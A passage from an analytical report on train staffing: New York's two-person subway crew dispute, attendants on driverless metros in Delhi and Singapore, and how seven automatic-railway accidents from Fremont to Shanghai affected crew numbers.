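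Jobs were clearly part of the motive, but the emergency argument has some merit. When passengers fled a smoky six-car train at Clapham Common in London in 2023, the lone driver was at one end of it. Even the Empire Center, which wanted one-person trains, thought the MTA still had to work out whether it could evacuate them quickly at rush hour. The New York services that opponents of the bill cite as proof of safety use short trains and mostly run when few people are travelling, so their record doesn't show whether a long, crowded train could be evacuated quickly.

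Opponents put more weight on cost and service. Crews are the main expense of running an extra train, so a second person makes it harder to add trains at quiet times. When engineers closed the 63rd Street tunnel in 2023 and 2024, the MTA could not run enough extra R trains to compensate, largely because it was short of operators. The groups also warned that the bill would waste the money going into new signals. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) puts that spending at $5.4 billion in the MTA's 2025–29 programme and $5.0 billion in the one before. "Waste" is too strong a word, because new signals let London run more trains on lines that kept their drivers, and a conductor in the middle of the train does not prevent that.

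### A comparison of 400 lines

In November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, researchers at New York University published a comparison of train crew sizes on more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines. The lines were in 36 cities, in countries including China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. According to a summary from the university's Marron Institute, fewer than 6.25 percent of the lines used two-person crews, and the rest had one person or nobody. Reinvent Albany's *94% of World's Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) gives the number of lines as 270, but the institute says more than 400.

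This is good evidence that big cities can run trains without a conductor. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the headline figure is a count of lines and includes no accident rates. A short automated line counts the same as one that carries hundreds of thousands of people a day. The figure also does not separate lines with platform screen doors or cameras from lines without them, although such equipment often does part of the conductor's job.

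The researchers also took part in the dispute. The Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* says the study gave Hochul and the MTA a "credible counternarrative". Eric Goldwyn, a co-author, later signed the open letter against a new version of the bill. This involvement explains why the union treated the study as an attack, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

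John Samuelsen, the TWU's international president, replied that "there's no subway system in the world like the NYC subway system". Alon Levy, another co-author, answered him in Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn’t Special* (2025). Before the pandemic, New York's network ranked about twelfth in the world by ridership. Its longest trains are 183 metres, compared with 200 metres for some in Tokyo and 205 for those on London's Elizabeth line. Trains in London and Tokyo are also more crowded. Levy compared the 30,000 passengers an hour in each direction on New York's 4 and 5 trains with 55,000 on the RER A in Paris. That comparison overstates the gap between the two cities, since New York's 53rd Street tunnel carried about 52,600 an hour into Manhattan in 1989. But Levy is right that other cities run longer and more crowded trains with fewer staff.

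Samuelsen also made an argument that no comparison of this kind could rebut. A reader of Levy's post quoted him as telling the *New York Times*, "It doesn't really matter to us what the data shows", and adding that a conductor makes trips "visibly safer". Passengers may well feel safer when they can see a staff member at the middle of the platform. That is a reason to pay for conductors even if they prevent few accidents, but it is not the argument in the bill.

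### Why the veto changed so little

Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025, writing in her message that one-person operation "is safe". She also objected that the bill would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service and limit what the MTA could gain from modern trains and signals (Lassen, 2025, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*).

Both chambers of the New York legislature had passed the bill by far more than the two-thirds needed to override a governor's veto, but the Marron Institute reported that nobody tried. Legislators may have voted for the bill partly to please the union, without caring much whether it became law.

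The union did not need the bill to stop the MTA from adding one-person trains on its own. Samuelsen called the veto "futile", and John Chiarello, who now leads Local 100, said that "our contract prohibits the further unilateral expansion of the practice". The veto let the MTA keep the one-person trains it already had but gave it no right to run more.

State law makes that contract unusually durable. New York's Taylor Law forbids public employees to strike. In exchange, Armlovich explains, the Triborough Amendment requires public employers to keep all the terms of an expired contract until they negotiate a new one. He gives one-person operation as an example of a change they cannot impose in the meantime. Private employers, by contrast, can change the terms once a contract expires.

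The New York union is therefore in a quite different position from the drivers in Paris, whose power came from being able to stop the trains. In New York, two-person crews continue by default, and management has to offer something to change that.

In March 2026 the bill's sponsors tried again with New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586* (2026), which would require a conductor "except where it is currently permissible" to run without one. Existing one-person trains could keep running, which removes the $10 million objection. The bill would also write the contract's limits into law, so union leaders could no longer trade them away, as they nearly did in 2008. On 5 June the Assembly substituted an amended Senate version for its own, according to FastDemocracy's *A 10706* (2026).

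### Five sums that are easy to confuse

By Hochul's figure, putting conductors back on trains that already run without them would have cost $10 million a year. The much larger sums in the debate are savings the MTA might make by taking conductors off other trains. Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question* blurs this distinction by saying that legislators had blocked a move that could have saved as much as $442 million, when the contract had already blocked it.

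| Amount a year | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Cost of returning conductors to existing one-person services | Hochul's veto message, 2025 |
| $36.5 million | Saving from one job fewer per train on the L and 7 | Citizens Budget Commission, 2026 |
| $221 million | Saving from halving the number of conductors | Armlovich, 2021 |
| $442 million | All projected spending on subway conductors in 2024 | Armlovich, 2021 |
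| $500 million | Saving from one-person operation on the whole subway | Citizens Budget Commission, 2026 |

Armlovich proposed removing 1,582 conductors' jobs by 2024, half the total, to save $221 million. He did not expect the MTA to save the full $442 million soon, because other American cities had made the change gradually. The groups that wrote to Hochul in 2025 used only the larger figure. Streetsblog NYC's *The price is wrong* (2022) attributed the $221 million to an MTA study, but it matches Armlovich's number exactly, so the two are probably the same estimate.

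New costs would offset some of these savings. The MTA would have to pay for training and for cameras or mirrors on curved platforms, and the union would presumably want a higher wage for operators working alone, as it did in 2008. Armlovich expects the equipment and training to cost little compared with the savings.

He also thought the MTA might be able to cut the jobs without layoffs, by letting conductors retire and hiring new operators only from among the conductors. Chicago used both retirements and layoffs when it made the change between 1997 and 2000. A promise of no layoffs would be close to what drivers got in Nuremberg and Paris.

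The commission's 2026 proposal differs in that it suggests cutting the operator's job on the L and 7, because the operator on an automatic train has so little to do. Whichever job is cut, one person would remain on board to work the doors and take over in a breakdown, much as on London's Victoria line. But operators and conductors hold different jobs within the same union, so which job is cut could determine who resists.

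### The contract dispute of 2026

Local 100's contract, which covered more than 40,000 subway and bus workers, ran out on 15 May 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *This should never have happened* (2026). Streetsblog had suggested after the veto that the union might use the next round of bargaining to seek a two-person requirement for every train. The MTA had its own financial reasons to bring up crew size. The Citizens Budget Commission forecasts that the authority will fall $300 million short in 2027 and $900 million short by 2030, and one-person operation on every line would cover more than half of the 2030 gap.

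Yet crew size does not seem to have been a main issue for either side. The MTA's opening demands included raising workers' health contributions from 2 percent to 12 percent and introducing $150 co-payments, according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026). The MTA also prioritized reducing chronic absence. When the commission published its proposal on 2 November, in the middle of the talks, Samuelsen dismissed it as something people had been proposing for "dozens of years".

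Chiarello reached a tentative deal with raises of 4 and 4.5 percent over two years and no increase in health contributions. On 20 November the union's executive committee overwhelmingly rejected it. Two union sources blamed the rejection on heavier penalties for chronic absence, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). A historian of Local 100 said the committee had never before rejected a contract the union's president had put forward.

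Chiarello took the deal to the larger executive board anyway on 25 November. Only the board can decide whether to recommend it to the members, who would then vote. Under the TWU's constitution, Samuelsen, who has been feuding with Chiarello since the summer, must also approve any contract in writing. A future deal on one-person trains would have to get past all of them, and stiffer absence rules were enough to turn the committee against this one.

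If the board rejects the contract too, talks may not resume until 2027. In the meantime the terms of the expired contract still apply, and the MTA cannot take the conductors off the L and 7 without the union's agreement.

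## Attendants on lines that do not need drivers, 2003 to 2026

A union contract keeps conductors on New York's trains. Many newer lines elsewhere can run trains without staff on board, but their operators still put staff on them, sometimes for years.

### How far unattended lines have spread

At the end of 2018, the world had 1,026 km of unattended metro lines, and UITP expected the length to triple to about 3,080 km by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km at the end of 2023, 11 percent of all metro length. The length had more than doubled but was about 800 km short of the forecast.

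A study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger gives a much lower figure for 2023, which Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports as 1,686 km, or 9 percent of the world total. The study may have used older data, because those numbers imply a world total of about 18,700 km, which is close to UITP's total for the end of 2021 and well below its 20,453 km for 2023. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international arm, RATP Dev, puts the current length at over 2,300 km. That figure is probably out of date, because it barely exceeds UITP's count for 2023, and Riyadh has opened 176 km since then.

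Much of the shortfall was in China, where UITP had expected 40 unattended lines and over 1,200 km by 2023. China had 32 percent of the world's unattended length, or about 730 km, so it accounts for roughly 470 of the missing 800 km. UITP had also expected unattended operation to become the usual design for new lines, rising from 10 percent of the length in planning and construction to 48 percent by 2022. But UITP found that only 10 percent of the new length in the period to the end of 2020 was unattended. Its yearly totals imply that the share rose to about 32 percent over the next three years, so cities were switching to unattended lines, but later than UITP had expected.

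Automated metros grew faster than UITP had forecast. *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* appeared in International Railway Journal when the world had 53 automated lines, and by UITP's own count their combined length passed 2,200 km about two years early.

UITP counts lines by their design, so these totals do not measure how many trains run without staff. Its 2023 figures include India, although Delhi's trains still carried operators that year. They would also include Beijing's Yanfang line, which opened in December 2017 as China's first unattended line built with domestic technology, whether or not attendants rode on it. The count is therefore least useful for judging staffing in China, which has the most unattended track.

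### Delhi's attendants

In April 2016 the head of Delhi's metro, Mangu Singh, said passengers could expect to travel in a driverless train by the end of 2017. The Christian Science Monitor's *India's driverless Metro* reported that operators would run the new trains for their first year. The Magenta line opened in December 2017 with trains equipped for unattended operation. The Metro Rail Guy's *PM Modi Flags off Delhi Metro's Driverless Train Services* (2020) reports that the metro ran them at GoA2, with drivers. By the opening, the metro planned to use drivers for about two years because staff needed to get used to the new signalling, according to The Better India.

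Attendants replaced the drivers on 28 December 2020. Twelve days earlier, the Government of India had issued its *Metro Railways General Rules, 2020*, which define unattended operation as having "no regulatory requirement" for an attendant on the train. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Metro Rail Application of Special Procedure Driverless Train Operation* reproduces what appear to be the earlier rules. They said that an employee "will be on board" and set no end date for this requirement, although they also described a mode with nobody on board.

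National law no longer required an attendant on every driverless train, but Delhi kept them for more than four years. The metro still needed approval to withdraw them from the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety, the government's safety regulator. It withdrew them in stages, which an official described to the news agency PTI, as reported in The Patriot's *Pink line to go driverless, Delhi metro to rank among world’s largest*.

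| From | Staff on Magenta line trains |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | A driver in the cab |
| December 2020 | An attendant on board who can take over |
| May 2024 | An operator in the cab, with the partition door removed and the controls gradually covered |
| August 2024 | An operator anywhere on the train, then on every other train only |
| May 2025 | Nobody |

In July 2024, *Delhi Metro Magenta Line becomes driverless* (Kunal, 2024) reported that attendants were already riding on only every third or fourth train. The official's account is probably more accurate, since it gives a date for each stage.

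The metro had planned to keep operators on board for a year, but they had stayed for almost seven and a half. Its reasons changed over that time. First it was testing new trains, then its staff had to learn the signalling. When the driverless service began, an official said that operators would stay to guide people, according to an Indian Express report on the website of Hardeep Singh Puri, the minister then responsible for metros. On the Pink line, which followed in November 2021, the metro kept an operator on board "to instil a sense of confidence and assistance", Railway Gazette reported. Each reason is plausible, but confidence is harder to test than signalling, so it is harder to know when the operator can leave.

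Delhi eventually set a test for withdrawing attendants. Metro Rail Today reports that safety trials, runs with no staff on board and certification by independent assessors must all come before the commissioner's clearance. The published accounts give no failure rate or recovery time that the trains had to achieve. Still, once the withdrawal had defined stages and someone to approve each one, it took only a year. The Pink line began the same stages in March 2025, and the official expected it to finish in about seven months. By then, the commissioner could presumably draw on the Magenta line's record.

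Even so, Delhi also plans to start its next lines with attendants on board, according to Construction World's *Delhi Metro advances towards unmanned operations on Pink, Magenta Lines*.

### Singapore puts more staff on its trains

Singapore increased staffing on its driverless North East line, which opened in 2003. The operator, SBS Transit, at first put staff on trains at peak hours and on every other train, and then, in the late 2010s, on every train all day. TheEdge reposted the Straits Times report on a British rail forum under the misleading title *Driverless trains so good drivers re-introduced on line in Singapore*. These staff are attendants, and the trains still drive themselves. SBS Transit said the trained attendants reassured passengers and restored service faster after a fault. SMRT, another operator, was also staffing its driverless Circle line.

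No regulator appears to have ordered this. SBS Transit described it as the result of its own review, and Singapore's Land Transport Authority supported it. When a newspaper reader asked for a review of the need for staff on driverless trains, the authority's deputy chief executive argued in *Manpower still needed for effective MRT operations* (Chua, 2020) that staff on the spot can diagnose faults quickly, drive a train to a platform if necessary, look out for security threats and help passengers. He said operators deployed more of them at peak times, when one delayed train affects many others. He gave no date or test for withdrawing them.

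The trains have no separate cab, so attendants share the front with passengers. RailTravel Station's *Closure of Front Section on Circle Line, North East Line, Downtown Line* describes how operators closed off that section on many trains to distance attendants from passengers.

Delhi and Singapore each had a period with staff on every other train, and then made opposite decisions. Staffing every other train is close to an experiment, because the operator can compare how long trains with and without an attendant take to recover from similar faults on the same line. Neither city's published explanation includes such a comparison, so readers cannot tell whether Singapore's trains failed more often than Delhi's or Singapore was less willing to accept delays.

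Delhi's attendants were there for a trial that could end, whereas Singapore's had become part of normal operation, like those on London's Docklands railway. Attendants leave if the trial has a test for ending it and the line passes; otherwise they stay until somebody asks again whether they are needed, as the newspaper reader did.

A useful test of whether attendants can be withdrawn must also include trains running without staff. In Nuremberg, service staff often dealt with door faults before passengers noticed them. An operator that looked only at the punctuality of staffed trains could easily conclude that the equipment was ready, even though staff were making up for its faults.

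### What an attendant can do

Under India's rules, if an unattended train stops between stations, the controller first tries to restart it remotely. If that fails, an attendant has to take over, and the controller must send one if none is on board. The attendant drives slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. If the train still will not move, the controller can authorise the attendant to switch off the train's protection equipment and drive to a suitable station.

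An attendant on board therefore saves the time it takes someone to reach the train. This can matter a great deal because passengers may not wait, as the Vancouver breakdown of July 2014 showed. But the attendant cannot repair a failed trackside control computer, and under the Indian rules needs the controller's permission for most of these steps.

Evacuation depends more on having an attendant on board. If a train without one derails or breaks down, the Indian rules let the controller unlock the evacuation door remotely and ask passengers to wait for staff. In a fire or other emergency that cannot wait, the controller can tell passengers to get out by themselves. An attendant could lead them, or at least see which way the smoke was moving.

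Lawrence Hanley, who led a North American transit workers' union, made a broader version of this argument when Delhi announced its driverless trains in 2016. He told The Christian Science Monitor that removing staff would expose passengers to whatever anyone might do on a train "with absolutely nobody in charge". He overlooked the controllers, who are in charge of the train and can usually see inside it, but they can't separate two people who are fighting or help someone who has collapsed. Attendants can sometimes do this, and the sight of them may prevent some trouble, although Singapore's authority gave no crime figures to show this.

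Reassuring passengers is the reason for keeping attendants that is most likely to fade with time. RATP Dev found that in some places passengers want to see staff, especially when a line is new. It also warned that incidents on unattended trains can escalate faster if passengers feel that nobody is looking after them. After a few years, an operator might therefore need fewer attendants on an ordinary day but still need to get staff to a stopped train quickly.

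An attendant on a driverless train cannot always take control of it immediately. On Delhi's driverless trains, a cover normally hides the driving controls, and an attendant who has to take over must open it and wait for the display to come on. Under the Indian rules, attendants are also supposed to keep a general lookout through the front window, but from August 2024 Delhi let them stand anywhere on the train. An attendant in the last car could help a passenger there but could not see the track ahead.

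In April 2025, a Sydney train ran with a door open. The two staff members on board could keep people away from the gap, but the control centre applied the brakes. Sydney's trains can run without staff, so the presence of staff that morning does not show that a rule required anyone to be on board.

India's rules also require attendants to return when equipment fails. A train whose cameras are not working at the start of the day may run only with an attendant. If the radio link fails during a trip, the train continues to the next station, where an attendant boards. If trackside equipment fails, the controller must arrange staff for every later train through that section. So a line that has withdrawn its attendants still needs people who can drive, and they will get less practice than before.

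### The skills that attendants seldom use

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The person must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Manual skill declines without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when they have to take over. Taking over also tends to require more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. She added that the first people to monitor an automatic system often rely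 on what they learned when they ran it by hand, and that their successors will never have had that practice.

The railway evidence best supports the part of this argument about watching. In the Stratford accident of 2023, most of the drivers did not see the man on the track. The former drivers who helped line 14 in Paris run more smoothly fit her point about the first generation, since they relied on what they had learned on lines with drivers.

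The evidence that skill declines is weaker. Paris managers blamed lost practice for the signals that drivers passed at danger in the 1970s, but other causes were possible. The Docklands attendant who derailed a train in 2009 had received poor training in driving by hand, so he may never have had the skill. In none of these cases did anyone measure the same person's driving before and after years of automatic operation.

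Bainbridge's argument also applies only to work that attendants rarely do. A Docklands attendant closes the doors at every stop, so gets plenty of practice. An attendant in Singapore may help passengers every day but seldom have to drive.

She mainly recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Paris had already moved towards hand control by bringing back manual driving. But she pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. RATP Dev recommends simulated crises and repeated drills for control-centre staff and supervisors on driverless lines, since they too get little practice with real emergencies.

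Under India's modest national minimum for training, a new attendant must make three round trips on a line, one of them at night, before working alone. An attendant who has not operated a train there for a year needs one refresher trip, or three after a longer absence. These trips teach the route and need not include a breakdown, although individual metros can require more training. Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their staff would have the fewest chances to learn from real failures.

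## What accidents did to staffing, 1972 to 2026

Seven serious accidents on automatic urban railways between 1972 and 2022 show how operators and regulators react. In three of them, the automatic train that crashed already had an operator in the cab, so those three also provide evidence of how much protection a person on board provides.

### A wrong speed command at Fremont

On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a train under automatic control failed to slow down as it approached Fremont, the end of the line. *Fixing BART* (Friedlander, 1975) traces the failure to a crystal oscillator, a part that sets the frequency of an electronic circuit. The fault caused the automatic driving equipment to transmit the wrong speed command. The train ran through the station into a sandpile that BART had installed for overruns, but nobody died.

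Equipment that checks a train's speed against a command cannot help if the command is wrong. The operator could brake by hand, but had only the last stretch of track to realise that the train was not slowing as it should.

Investigators then found a second weakness. Friedlander reports in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* that the train detection system could become unsafe if several circuits failed at once, and that BART would have to redesign the controls before it could run a full service safely. After a panel of experts issued a report, BART turned to a million-dollar backup for its train protection and kept one operator on each train.

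*Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development*, a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, recommended abandoning the "fail-safe" concept and managing safety systematically instead. "Fail-safe" is the idea that designers can make every fault leave the system in a safe state.

### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

The Washington metro's worst accident began in the protection layer, which used track circuits to locate trains. In a track circuit, a transmitter sends a signal through a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, and when the receiver stops getting it, the system treats the section as occupied.

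On 17 June 2009 the metro replaced part of a circuit near Fort Totten station and turned up the transmitter's power. IEEE Spectrum quotes the investigators' finding that from then on the circuit's electronics produced a spurious signal that resembled the real one. The receiver therefore kept getting a signal even when a train was in the section, so the section appeared empty.

This went on for five days. Trains usually rolled through the section and reappeared in the next one, and operators reported no problem. The control centre received so many track-circuit alarms every day that its staff were unlikely to spot the one that mattered.

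On 22 June the operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against the rules for the rush hour, and more slowly than the signals allowed. When the system stopped detecting the train, it sent a zero-speed command, and the train stopped inside the faulty section. The system should then have kept the following train, number 112, clear of train 214. The NTSB found that it instead went on sending train 112 commands to proceed until the moment of impact, which the agency's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) puts at about 4.58 in the afternoon. Deborah Hersman of the NTSB told Congress that nine people died, including the operator of train 112, and that emergency services took 52 to hospital.

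The operator had applied the emergency brake, but too late. Four years earlier, near Rosslyn station, the same kind of failure had kept the system from detecting a train, but operators there saw the danger and stopped in time. After Rosslyn, the metro's engineers devised a better test for track circuits, which would probably have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but the metro never made it routine.

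### Washington goes back to manual driving

The metro switched off automatic driving after the collision. Each train still had one operator, but now that operator drove it.

Manual driving did not address the cause. The faulty circuit failed to detect trains whether a computer or a person was driving, and an operator driving by hand relied on speed commands from the same equipment. At most, the operator would pay more attention to the track and might doubt a wrong command sooner. The metro replaced the suspect track-circuit equipment as a separate repair.

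The Washington metro resumed automatic driving on the Red Line, where the 2009 collision had happened, on 15 December 2024, and on its other lines during 2025. It first had to retest the system, train its operators to use it and get the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, as it had for automatic doors. NTSB had listed an ineffective oversight committee that lacked authority among the collision's contributing causes, and the local governments later replaced that committee with the commission, which could give orders.

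In the meantime, passengers had longer and rougher journeys, because operators do not accelerate and brake as consistently as a computer. Manual driving was a precaution, but it also created safety risks, because operators sometimes ran past a platform or a red signal, which automatic driving is meant to prevent.

The fifteen years don't show how long the repair itself took, because the metro also had other safety problems to deal with, including smoke in a tunnel that killed a passenger in 2015 and a derailment in 2021. Restoring automatic driving was also less urgent once operators were driving every train and the service worked tolerably well.

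### A driver who did not know what could fail

On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore ran into a stationary one at Joo Koon station on the East-West Line. Both had drivers, and the moving train was in automatic mode. In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018), the minister said that 37 people were injured, including four staff of the operator, SMRT, and that all had left hospital within a week.

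The line was running its old and new signalling systems side by side during the changeover. The new system surrounds each train with a stretch of track that other trains may not enter, which engineers called a protective bubble. According to Malay Mail (2017), the first train left its depot with additional software protection but lost it when passing a faulty signalling circuit. The new system then registered the train as having three cars instead of six, so the second train's equipment miscalculated the gap and moved that train forward.

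The driver had an emergency stop button and could have switched to slow manual driving. But Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, explained that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that the bubble could disappear. Thales, which supplied the system, had not foreseen the sequence of faults that removed the bubble. According to the train's logs, the driver could not brake in time.

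A driver was present and could have stopped the train, but had no reason to until the last moment. Warning drivers about the fault might have helped, but adding another driver who also did not know about it probably would not have.

Thales corrected the software and agreed to set up a simulator in Singapore for testing. The authorities separated the new extension from the rest of the line until the whole line used the new signalling, and sped up the changeover. None of the measures Khaw listed changed the number of staff on trains.

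### Osaka and Yokohama, with nobody on board

Osaka's New Tram opened in March 1981 but did not run unattended until October 1991, according to *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会* (2019), the papers of a panel on driverless railways at Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). On 5 October 1993, a train overran its stopping point at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the buffers. MLIT's list of serious accidents, *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故（昭和63年以降）*, records 215 people injured and no deaths. The Japan Times (2019) reported that investigators blamed a system malfunction.

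Somebody at the front might have noticed that the train was not braking and used an emergency brake, if the fault had left one working. When Osaka restarted the service in November 1993, computers still drove the trains, but the city put attendants on board. It withdrew the attendants in February 2000.

The second Japanese accident, on Yokohama's Seaside Line, is the best documented of the seven. On the evening of 1 June 2019, an unattended train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus went backwards into the buffers instead. Early reports gave 14 or 15 injured. The Japan Transport Safety Board's official investigation report, *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), gives the final figure as 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of whom needed more than 30 days of treatment.

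Two wires run the length of the train and carry the direction of travel to the motors, one for outbound and one for inbound. The outbound wire had probably touched a steel edge since the train was built, and years of vibration wore through the insulation. The wire broke during an outbound trip less than an hour and a half before the crash. The train kept going because the motor controller was set to keep the last direction it had received if both wires went dead. The trip back to Shin-Sugita was also normal because the inbound wire still worked. When the train then had to turn round, the controller received no outbound command, so it kept the inbound one and the train ran towards the buffers.

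Other equipment could have caught this but did not. The station's computer checked the direction using a different wire, which selects the leading cab, and that one was correct. The train's device for detecting backward movement worked only if one of the direction wires was live. Controllers received no alarm before departure.

The design combined two features that had each worked well elsewhere and were dangerous only together. On ordinary trains with this type of motor controller, a broken direction wire also cuts off the command to apply power. The line's older trains sent the two commands separately, but their motors had no memory for direction. The railway thought the manufacturer was leading the work of integrating the parts, while the manufacturer said it could not understand every function of the specialised automatic driving equipment.

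The investigators said they would expect the crew of a staffed train to notice such a movement and stop. The timings support this. The train took about eight seconds to cover some 25 metres and reach 25 km/h. If it accelerated evenly, it had gone only about six metres after four seconds, so a driver who braked by then would have had a good chance of stopping before the buffers. But drivers do not always stop when they notice a problem. In another case, the Japan Transport Safety Board found that a faulty component kept applying power to a train and that the driver carried on after noticing something abnormal.

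Yokohama brought staff back and then removed them again within a few months. Service resumed on 4 June with drivers operating the trains by hand, at about 60 percent of the usual frequency. City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドライン 自動運転再開後の状況について* (2019), a report to a city council committee, gives the later stages:

- On 31 August automatic driving resumed with safety staff on board.
- On 6 September the trains ran unattended again, while staff watched from the platforms at the ends of the line.
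- On 5 October the railway withdrew the watchers and went back to supervising from the control centre.

By then the railway had changed the software so that the motors would not run without a direction command, and so that a train moving without one would brake. It had also inspected the wiring on every train of that type.

The ministry's response on other lines was even shorter. On 3 June it told Japan's six other operators of driverless trains to take particular care where trains reverse, and some staff watched departures from the platforms. All six operators showed that their trains would not move if the same wire broke. According to MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第１回）概要* (2019), the panel agreed on 14 June that the operators could stop posting watchers but should monitor departures more closely from their control centres.

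### Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai

A manually driven train caused the collision on Kuala Lumpur's normally unattended Kelana Jaya line on 24 May 2021. After a fault, an employee was moving an empty train by hand. He drove it in the wrong direction, and it collided with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers in the tunnel near KLCC station. Officials initially said that 47 passengers had serious injuries and the other 166 minor ones. The transport ministry's investigation blamed human error.

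When a train is under manual control, part of the system that keeps trains apart may no longer protect it. Its safety then depends on the driver and the control centre having the same understanding of where it is and which way it should go. A better automatic driver would not have corrected that misunderstanding, and neither would an attendant on the passenger train. An attendant at the front might have seen the other train's lights, but would have had only seconds to brake.

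The line's ordinary trains kept running without drivers. Staffing them would have done little about the cause, which was the rules and training for moving a faulty train. The Docklands derailment of 2009 also happened when a member of staff took over after a signalling failure.

An elderly woman died on 22 January 2022 after the platform doors trapped her as she was getting off a train at Qi'an Road, on Shanghai's unattended line 15. A station worker had gone to help her but did not save her. Anyone caught in the narrow space between the platform doors and the train depends on sensors or staff to keep the train from leaving. An attendant controlling the doors could perhaps have held the train, but not one elsewhere on board. It is unclear whether Shanghai changed its staffing because of her death.

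### Accidents that drivers cause

Drivers also cause accidents, some of them far worse. On 25 April 2005, a commuter train at Amagasaki, Japan, entered a curve at 115 km/h where the limit was 70. Railway Gazette reported that the driver never applied the emergency brake. The derailment killed 107 people, including the driver, and injured 562 by the ministry's count.

The ministry's list, which runs from 1988 to 2014, includes four accidents in which drivers passed or misread signals or, at Amagasaki, went too fast. These four accidents killed 109 people and injured 958 in total. Two more began while staff were dealing with faulty equipment. At Shigaraki in 1991, a train left despite a signal stuck at red, without the substitute safety procedure, and the collision killed 42 people. At Toride in 1992, a mistake in handling a breakdown left a train with poor brakes, and one person died. The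 Osaka train is the only driverless one on the list.

These counts don't account for how many journeys each type of train makes. Japan has far more driven trains than driverless ones, so driven trains would have more accidents even if each journey were equally safe. The list also leaves out smaller accidents such as Yokohama's.

The ministry's dates give a rough accident rate for driverless lines. By June 2019, seven Japanese lines had run unattended for a combined 160 years or so, excluding the years when Osaka had attendants. In that time at least two trains hit the buffers and injured passengers, or roughly one for every 80 years of service. But this rate gives a line with short trains and few stations the same weight as a busy one, and two accidents are too few for a stable rate. A useful comparison would compare injuries per passenger or per train-kilometre on unattended lines with those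 on driven metros that have similar protection, platform doors and traffic.

When comparing the safety of driverless and driven trains, it matters most that both have similar protection equipment. Equipment that enforced the speed limit at Amagasaki would have slowed the train with the driver still in the cab. Comparing a modern driverless metro with an old railway that lacks such equipment mostly measures the effect of the equipment, and wrongly attributes it to the absence of a driver.

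### What happened to the staff

| Accident | Deaths and injuries | What failed | Could a person on board have prevented it? | Staffing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont, 1972 | No deaths | Speed command | The operator did not | One operator, as before |
| Osaka, 1993 | 215 injured | Stopping at a terminus | Possibly | Attendants for over six years |
| Fort Totten, 2009 | 9 killed, 52 taken to hospital | Train detection | The operator braked too late | One operator, driving by hand until 2024–25 |
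| Joo Koon, 2017 | 37 injured | Software that kept trains apart | Only if warned of the fault | No change among the measures announced |
| Yokohama, 2019 | 17 injured | Direction wire and motor control | Probably | Drivers, then safety staff, for three months |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | 213 injured, by the first official count | Manual driving in the wrong direction | Unlikely | Ordinary trains still driverless |
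| Shanghai, 2022 | 1 killed | Protection at the platform doors | Perhaps | Unclear |

Most often, engineers or managers corrected the fault and the number of staff on the trains stayed the same. Staff returned to trains after only two of the accidents, in Osaka and Yokohama. Both lines had been running without staff on board, and it was easy to imagine a staff member stopping the train. Both later removed the staff again.

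Yokohama may have needed only three months because the fault was easy to demonstrate. Engineers found the broken wire within two weeks and could reproduce its effect. The ministry's panel judged the proposed repairs effective partly because other operators already used similar ones, according to MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019). Osaka may have been more cautious because it had far more injured passengers or because it had much less experience of unattended trains, but two cases are too few to show which mattered more.

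The Washington accident changed the operator's duties for fifteen years but added no one to the train. This was the longest-lasting change from any of the seven accidents.

Accidents could also discourage cities from ever removing drivers, which the table would not show. After the Yokohama crash, Tokyo Metro, which runs automatic trains with drivers, told grape Japan that there "absolutely must be a driver on board" to respond to an emergency. But the company already had that policy, so its answer is not evidence that the crash changed anyone's plans.

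## Regulators and liability when no driver is aboard

Yokohama's railway could take its safety staff off the trains after three months because engineers had found one fault and could demonstrate the repair. An operator that wants to run a whole line with no staff on board must make a much broader case, showing that equipment or staff elsewhere will do everything a driver did to keep people safe.

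The international standard IEC 62290 describes the control system of an urban railway and the grades of automation. A second standard, IEC 62267, sets safety requirements that, in the words of the IEC's catalogue, "compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant staff", and has a separate clause on converting existing lines.

Neither standard determines whether a particular line may run unattended. In 2011 the IEC published a hazard analysis to accompany IEC 62267. It lists possible safeguards against each hazard, but the local transport authority and safety regulator choose which to require. They may decide that a hazard needs no safeguard, because the risk people will tolerate varies with "the local safety culture".

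### A person on the track

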